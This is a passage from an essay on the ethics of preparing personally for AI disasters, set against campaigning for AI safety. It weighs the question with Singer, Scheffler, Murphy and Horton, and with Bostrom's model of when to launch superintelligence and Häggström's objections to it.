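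Jurkovic's advice to store two weeks of food is for a breakdown of daily life that most people would survive, while the rules are for the takeover. An unfriendly reader who missed this distinction could think the food too small a response to a coin toss for humanity and conclude that he doesn't mean what he says. Even if the entire 20% were a survivable disruption, and supplies lowered the risk of dying in it by one percentage point, they would save one person in 500. That is worth a trip to the supermarket, but nearly all of the danger would remain. The letter's proportions are about right, because most of it concerns the shared danger and the household advice is brief and inexpensive to follow.

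The food advice gives readers no extra reason to take Jurkovic seriously, because by then the British government was telling everyone to do much the same. A better reason is that he put his name and profession to a dated forecast, the shorter end of which will look either right or embarrassingly wrong within 13 months.

His letter is addressed to loved ones, so it appeals neither to the reader's self-interest nor to the good of strangers. Jordan and colleagues mention concern for friends and family as an intermediate case that their messages did not test. Appealing to that concern may be the most natural way to talk about household supplies, because family members are the people who will use them.

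### When the prosocial frame is accurate

A prosocial description can be a claim about effects or about motives, and its accuracy depends on which. "This will help my neighbours" can be true even if the speaker is entirely selfish, but "I am doing this for my neighbours" is true only if helping them is the motive. Oliver wonders whether she was born with a wish to help or is "just anxious", and she may never find out, but her relatives will have food either way.

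Anyone who claims that an action helps others should say whom it helps, how, and roughly how much. In the earlier example of 1,000 households, the first family to store food keeps most of the benefit, so it can fairly say that its pantry helps others, but not that this is the pantry's main effect. If a cyberattack left hardly anyone able to get a delivery, it would be misleading for the family to mention the neighbours at all. Brooks's hope that prepared people will steer humanity through fails before the question of how much they would help, because Brooks doesn't say what they would do or for whom. The advice to put the phone away while driving easily meets all three requirements.

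Motives are harder to check, but they show where the best choice for the owner and the best choice for other people come apart.

| Step | Choice that suits the owner best | Choice to expect if others matter too |
|---|---|---|
| Respirator | A valve that makes breathing out easier | A filter on outgoing breath as well |
| Food and water | A secret store | A store that at least one neighbour knows about |
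| Timing | Buying whenever fear strikes, even in a shortage | Buying early, and going without extras in a shortage |
| Leaving the city | Going at the first sign of trouble | Checking first on the neighbour who can't leave |

Nobody has to choose the right-hand column every time. A family with a sick child has good reason to keep its water. But someone who always chooses the left-hand column and still talks about the community is using the community as cover. Henry isn't doing this, and he doesn't need prosocial wording. He says his shelter is for himself and his family, and he helps everyone else through his job and by giving away a third of his income.

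## How far a person may put their own survival first

Few people would blame Henry for planning a shelter when he already gives so much away, but most people give far less. Ruth, a hypothetical accountant with a month of unpaid leave, can either build a shelter in her garage or campaign for stricter controls on advanced AI. The shelter would raise her chance of survival by one percentage point, while campaigning would lower each person's risk of death by one in 10 billion. Across 8.2 billion people, campaigning would save 0.82 lives on average, compared with 0.01 for the shelter.

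The shelter would do about 80 times less good, but that alone doesn't make it wrong. Philosophers call an act supererogatory if it is good to do but not wrong to leave undone, and they disagree about whether a month like Ruth's on the campaign would qualify.

### Counting everyone equally

Peter Singer gave the most demanding answer in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), an essay about refugees from East Bengal who were dying for lack of food and medical care. He argued that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. In his example, someone who passes a shallow pond where a child is drowning should wade in, because muddy clothes matter far less than the child's life. He held that the duty is just as strong if the child is ten thousand miles away, or if other people are standing around the pond doing nothing.

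On this principle, Ruth should join the campaign. She can't excuse herself by saying that AI safety is the government's job. Singer observed that many people who say famine relief is the government's job take no political action. He sympathised with those who thought campaigning was more important than giving.

Singer also offered a weaker principle, under which we must prevent something very bad only if we can do so without giving up anything morally significant. Ruth could fairly reply that a percentage point of her chance of survival is morally significant. The weaker principle would therefore probably allow her to build the bunker, though it would rule out adding a cinema. Singer thought the stronger version was correct, and in a later postscript conceded that the weaker one makes the duty too easy to avoid.

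The comparison with the pond is flawed, though, because someone who wades in will almost certainly save the child, while Ruth will almost certainly save nobody. If the danger is extinction, her 0.82 expected lives come from a one in 10 billion chance of saving everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* describes an influential account in which we must help only if the action is likely to prevent a serious loss, alone or together with what others do, and carries no significant risk or cost for the helper. Ruth's month fails that test on its own. It might meet the first condition as part of a campaign that would probably succeed, but giving up the shelter would still be a significant cost.

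Singer's principle would also require more of Ruth after the month was over. Without abandoning it, he later suggested that publicly advocating a lower standard, such as giving 10% of one's income, might do more good. If the same standard applied to time, Ruth would owe about five weeks of a working year, a few days more than her month. She could spend the rest of the year as she liked, including on a shelter.

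### Counting oneself for more

Samuel Scheffler, another philosopher, wanted to leave people more room for their own lives. He started from an objection by Bernard Williams, who thought that a morality that always demands the best outcome cuts people off from the projects around which they have built their lives. Scheffler (1994), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, proposes a permission to give one's own interests more weight than other people's, up to some limit. If M is that extra weight, a person may choose the worse outcome when

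good lost overall ≤ M × the sacrifice that the better outcome would require of them.

For Ruth, the good lost is 0.81 lives (0.82 − 0.01) and the sacrifice is 0.01, so she may build the shelter if M is at least 81. Scheffler does not say how large M should be. He also leaves open whether some sacrifices are so great that morality can never require them.

A weight of 81 would excuse someone for refusing to run a risk of death above about 1.2% to save a stranger for certain, and few of us would call that refusal wrong. But it would also excuse them for refusing to spend $100 to spare a stranger the loss of $8,000, which seems callous. *Give Till It Hurts?* makes a similar objection, that Scheffler escapes the relentless demand to help the poorest only by making the duty to help implausibly weak.

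Scheffler's permission applies only if the chosen act passes the test against every better alternative. Ruth could spend one week on masks, food and a clean room, and three weeks on the campaign. Suppose that week raised her chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points, compared with one point for the shelter. The mixed plan would save about 0.62 lives on average, and her own chance of survival would be only 0.3 points lower than with the shelter. To justify choosing the shelter instead, she would need to give her own survival a weight of about 204. So at any weight between 81 and 204, she may decline to give the whole month to the campaign, but she may not spend all of it on the shelter.

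*Give Till It Hurts?* explains that other philosophers prefer to cap the total sacrifice that morality can demand. Ruth's obligation would then depend on how much she has already given. If the cap were a tenth of a person's time or income, Henry would have passed it long ago and could build whatever he liked, while Ruth would still owe the month.

### Doing a fair share

Ruth might accept that she has a duty to help but object that nearly everyone else is doing nothing. Liam Murphy takes this objection seriously in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000). He sees the duty to do good as a shared project, in which each person owes what they would owe if everyone did their part. Other people's failures don't increase that amount.

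Ruth's share of the work on AI risk depends on how much prevention the world needs. Charles Jones's range of 1 to 8% of GDP, applied to a 250-day working year, comes to between two and a half and 20 days a year per person. At the low end, Ruth could spend most of a month on her shelter after working for the campaign, while at the high end the campaign would take the whole working month. Her full share would be larger because Murphy's principle covers every good cause, not just AI safety.

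Singer had rejected this kind of reasoning in 1972. If everyone in a position like his gave £5, he wrote, there would be enough for the refugees, but it doesn't follow that £5 is all anyone owes when most people give nothing. *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008) adds that if we shouldn't have to suffer for other people's moral failings, neither should those who need our help, and their suffering is much worse.

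In *Fairness and Fair Shares*, Keith Horton (2011) defends a position in between. He considers Jane and John, who come across two drowning children. Each should save one, but John refuses. On Murphy's view, Jane has done her share by saving one child and need not save the other, even if the extra burden would be very small. Horton finds this hard to believe. He agrees that it is unfair to ask Jane for more, but says this objection is weak when the extra burden is small and gets stronger as the burden grows. On this account, Ruth should still write to her representative after she has done her share, since that takes half an hour, but she can reasonably complain if someone demands another three weeks.

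Unlike in Horton's pond, the people who do nothing about AI risk are also in danger. An adult who could have helped prevent a catastrophe and chose not to has a weaker claim on Ruth's extra weeks than a refugee has on Singer's money. The world's more than two billion children have done nothing to weaken their claim.

### Children and other dependants

Suppose Ruth has two young children, and the shelter would protect each of them as well as it protects her. It would then save 0.03 lives on average, still far fewer than the campaign. Singer takes into account any suffering that giving causes the giver's dependants, but he gives it no more weight than anyone else's suffering, so on his principle Ruth should still join the campaign. Many parents would reject that immediately because they believe they owe their own children a protection that they don't owe to strangers.

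Scheffler's account can accommodate part of this. If Ruth may weigh her children's survival as heavily as her own, the weight she needs to justify choosing the shelter over a full month of campaigning falls from 81 to about 26. Scheffler also suggests, in a footnote, that people who voluntarily take on an obligation usually give up the right to put their own interests ahead of those of the person they owe it to, though they may still set the obligation aside for the general good. Ruth could therefore spend the month on the campaign, but she couldn't leave her children without medicine to save money for a holiday.

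A stricter view would forbid even the campaign if it left Ruth's children less safe. Anyone who holds that view still has to specify how safe the children must be. Parents may take the small risk of driving their children to the seaside, so they don't have to remove every risk. Two weeks of food, a reserve of medicine and a mask that fits a small face seem a reasonable minimum, and getting them takes days rather than a month. Ruth may also build the shelter, but she doesn't owe it to her children.

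People who depend on someone have a claim on her. A parent who drives carefully is partly keeping an obligation to the people in the back seat and the one waiting at home, so "selfish" describes this poorly. The same is true of a careful driver who looks after a disabled brother or an elderly mother.

A person's role can also require them to prevent harm. Bernard Gert, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, believed that nobody has a general duty to help strangers. He thought we must avoid causing harm and carry out the duties of our roles, and that anything beyond that is an ideal rather than a requirement. On this view, an accountant could build a shelter without doing anything wrong, but the head of an AI company could not neglect safety to build one, because preventing harm from the company's products is part of the job.

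### Staying alive for the sake of the work

People who work on AI safety have another reason to look after themselves, because their work helps everyone. Even Singer accepts that people who wear themselves out become less effective. Scheffler traces this kind of argument to the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wrote that self-interest draws out most people's energies more fully than anything else.

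Scheffler distinguishes this argument from his own permission, which lets a person choose a worse outcome. The argument here justifies a certain amount of attention to oneself only because it produces the best outcome, so precautions are justified only while they save at least as much work as they displace. Ruth's shelter would save the safety researcher in the earlier example about 50 hours of work but take about 160 to build. If other people would have done 70% of the researcher's work anyway, as the student choosing a career assumed, the saving falls to about 15 hours.

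Peace of mind could make personal preparation worthwhile. If a researcher loses an hour of concentration each week to worry about an outage, and a stocked cupboard ends the worry, the time saved within a year makes up for a week spent on supplies. That is a good reason for the one-week limit in *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters*. It doesn't apply to people who worry more the more they prepare, because each finished task makes them think of another.

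The argument also applies only while the researcher has work to do. If the singularity goes well and the danger passes, the shared effort gains nothing from the researcher living another thousand years. Usefulness is therefore a reason to stay alive until the singularity, but not to want a long life afterwards. It also does little to justify a mask for the researcher's husband, unless his death would disrupt the work.

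Few people would want their usefulness to others to be the only justification for putting their own survival first. A good researcher would then have a stronger right to a respirator than a mediocre one, and would lose some of that right on retirement. This justification can also create obligations, since someone who claims an exemption because the world needs them would also have to give up risks such as motorcycling. People are poor judges of their own importance, so anyone who concludes that the world needs them to have a bunker should ask a colleague to check their reasoning.

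### If survivors live for thousands of years

A commenter on Jeff Kaufman's *Personal AI Planning* made an extreme case for self-concern. If AI becomes as powerful as some people hope and doesn't kill everyone, a person's situation at one crucial moment could matter enormously. They would need to be alive when life-extending treatments become available, and able to afford them. They might also want to upload their mind to a computer, or be well placed in a scramble for resources, perhaps an auction of whole solar systems. Because the outcome could determine "whether you live for the next million years", the commenter saw reasons to put more emphasis on health, money and power.

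A comment on *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* suggests that the amount a person has invested when growth takes off could fix their share of the universe's resources for up to billions of years. It suggests that almost nothing on sale today would be worth even a tiny reduction in that share, except things that extend one's life or reduce existential risk.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) calculates in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people who kept a healthy 20-year-old's yearly risk of death would live about 1,400 more years on average. On that figure, Ruth's shelter is worth 14 years to her, compared with 10,000 years if the figure were a million.

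But if Ruth can expect 1,400 years, so can everyone else who survives. The campaign's 0.82 lives are then worth about 1,150 years and the shelter is worth 14, so the ratio is still 82 to one. Longer lives multiply both sides by the same number, so they give an impartial person no more reason to favour their own survival. Scheffler's minimum weight also stays at 81.

Longer lifespans affect a cap on total sacrifice if the cap is in years of life. Suppose no one could be morally required to give up more than one expected year of life. With an ordinary lifespan, Ruth could forgo the shelter and stay well below the cap. With a lifespan of 1,400 years, her expected loss would be 14 times the cap, even though her risk of death would be the same. Anyone who favours a cap would probably do better to state it as a risk of death.

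The stakes would also be unequal if only some people could afford the treatment. A selfish person would then have a reason to save, but an impartial one would have a reason to campaign for everyone to have access. If Ruth outbids a stranger for a solar system, her gain is the stranger's loss, but she could live to 1,000 without shortening anyone else's life.

Even a purely selfish person should hesitate to take the million years literally. If they did, a trip with a one in a million chance of death would take a year off their expected life, and they would have to think hard before visiting their parents. Most people don't value time this way. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. The commenter on Kaufman's post admitted to not living by the argument, partly because they believed AI progress would probably stall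 first. They weren't sure this was rational.

### Investing in AI as a hedge

Storing food does less good than prevention, but it doesn't make a catastrophe more likely, whereas buying shares in AI companies might. The shares make sense as a hedge because they should rise in the same future in which wages collapse. Kaufman thought markets were probably underestimating AI, but hadn't acted on this because it was hard to tell which companies would win. The commenter on *Preparing for the apocalypse might help prevent it* refused to invest in AI for a moral reason, believing it would add to the risk of extinction.

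How much an investment adds to the risk depends on how much of the money helps to build more powerful systems. Suppose $1 trillion of investment raises the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. On average, $10,000 then raises it by one in a billion, which comes to 8.2 deaths. Someone who buys existing shares pays another investor, and helps the company only by supporting the share price, which makes it cheaper for the company to raise new money. If buying shares adds a hundredth as much risk, the $10,000 still causes 0.08 deaths on average, eight times as many as Ruth's shelter would prevent. If it adds a hundred-thousandth as much, the harm is trivial. These figures are invented, and the true fraction is very hard to estimate.

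If buying the shares does cause harm, the positions that excused building the shelter do not excuse the purchase. Murphy limits how much help a person owes, but this does not permit anyone to make the danger worse. Gert forbids causing harm, even though he does not require people to help at all. Scheffler observes that refraining from harm is usually less demanding than helping, since it leaves a person free to do almost anything else. An investor can buy something else and give up only the difference in expected return.

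The commenter's refusal is hard to carry out, though. Most pension funds that track the stock market hold AI companies, so many people who would never buy such shares already own some. Selling them would be awkward for most savers and make little difference. The objection is more serious for early investors in new AI companies, whose money directly funds development.

### Wanting the singularity sooner

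People who hope to live until the singularity can improve their chances by staying healthy or by making it come earlier. Someone with a terminal illness may have only the second option. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that some people who want superintelligence quietly admit that they seek personal immortality and would risk other people's lives to get it.

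Bostrom's working paper supplies an argument for haste that isn't selfish, because it counts everyone alive today. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most such deaths. In his simplest model, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises average life expectancy when

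(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

That model allows only a choice between launching now and never launching. A second one allows for delay while safety work reduces the risk. Let m be a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, m₁ the chance after a successful launch, and r the yearly rate at which safety work shrinks the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom's formula for the best date implies that the launch should come once that risk has fallen to

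(m − m₁) ÷ (m + r).

Until the risk of an AI catastrophe falls to a certain threshold, another year of safety work saves more years of life than are lost to ordinary deaths during that year. Bostrom sets the yearly chance of death at 1 in 40 before superintelligence and 1 in 1,400 after it. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the threshold is about 19%. The world should then wait around eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and a little over nine years if it starts at 50%.

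This is too hasty because the value of m is too high. A yearly risk of 1 in 40 would kill about 205 million people next year, but at 170,000 deaths a day, the actual total is about 62 million. It is lower because many people alive today are young and will not die for decades. With the actual death rate, the threshold is about 6%, and a world that started at 20% should wait for years, not months. The threshold would rise gradually as today's population aged.

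Individuals differ even more. If a launch carries a 20% risk, waiting a year lowers that risk by two percentage points. An average American of 30 has only about a 0.1% chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded. For someone with a one in ten chance of dying within the year, the figure is 8%. So on selfish grounds, a young person should want to wait and a very ill person should want the launch at once. Bostrom accepts that interests diverge in this way, and says that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier date. He adds that an old person may want a delay for a grandchild's sake, but that a young person may also want an earlier launch for a grandparent's sake.

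Anyone who lowers their own risk of dying can be more patient. Careful driving has only a tiny effect for a healthy young adult, but a treatment that slowed ageing would make a long delay much easier for everyone to accept.

Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving the work into secret military programmes. If he had to sum up his findings as advice, he would recommend moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to slow down before full deployment, when researchers can test the actual system and a short pause should improve safety the most.

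The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was appalled by Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that the paper does not address consent, and argues that nobody should launch superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He also finds its focus on people alive today strange, because Bostrom helped found longtermism, which stresses the interests of future generations. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. An opening note in the paper's forum version acknowledges that it leaves out future people, and says that an analysis including them might never get done.

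Häggström also doubts that most people want what the model assumes. He thinks most would find it absurd to be asked what risk of being killed in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, and would not agree even to 1%. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, and defended his approach as one part of a more complex view.

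The model also leaves out how the deaths are distributed. Bostrom notes that the risk can be read as the fraction of people the launch would kill. On that reading, a launch that killed 97% of humanity and gave the remaining 3% another 1,400 years would count as an improvement, because 3% of 1,400 is 42, slightly more than 40. Hardly anyone would accept that bargain on behalf of other people. Some of Bostrom's later models value extra years less the longer a life already is, which makes such gambles less attractive, but they still don't account for who agreed to them.

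Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that deploying AGI at a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Binder concluded that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because a technique that makes a launch less dangerous could lead an impatient person to go ahead while the danger is still too high for everyone else.

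A dying person does nothing wrong by hoping for an early singularity. Working to bring it forward is different, because it exposes billions of people, many with much longer to live, to a risk they haven't accepted. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement suggests other ways to pursue the same hope, including medical research, AI built for narrow scientific tasks, and preserving the brain after death until medicine can revive the patient. Nobody knows whether preservation will work, but a person who pays for it risks their own money without endangering anyone else.
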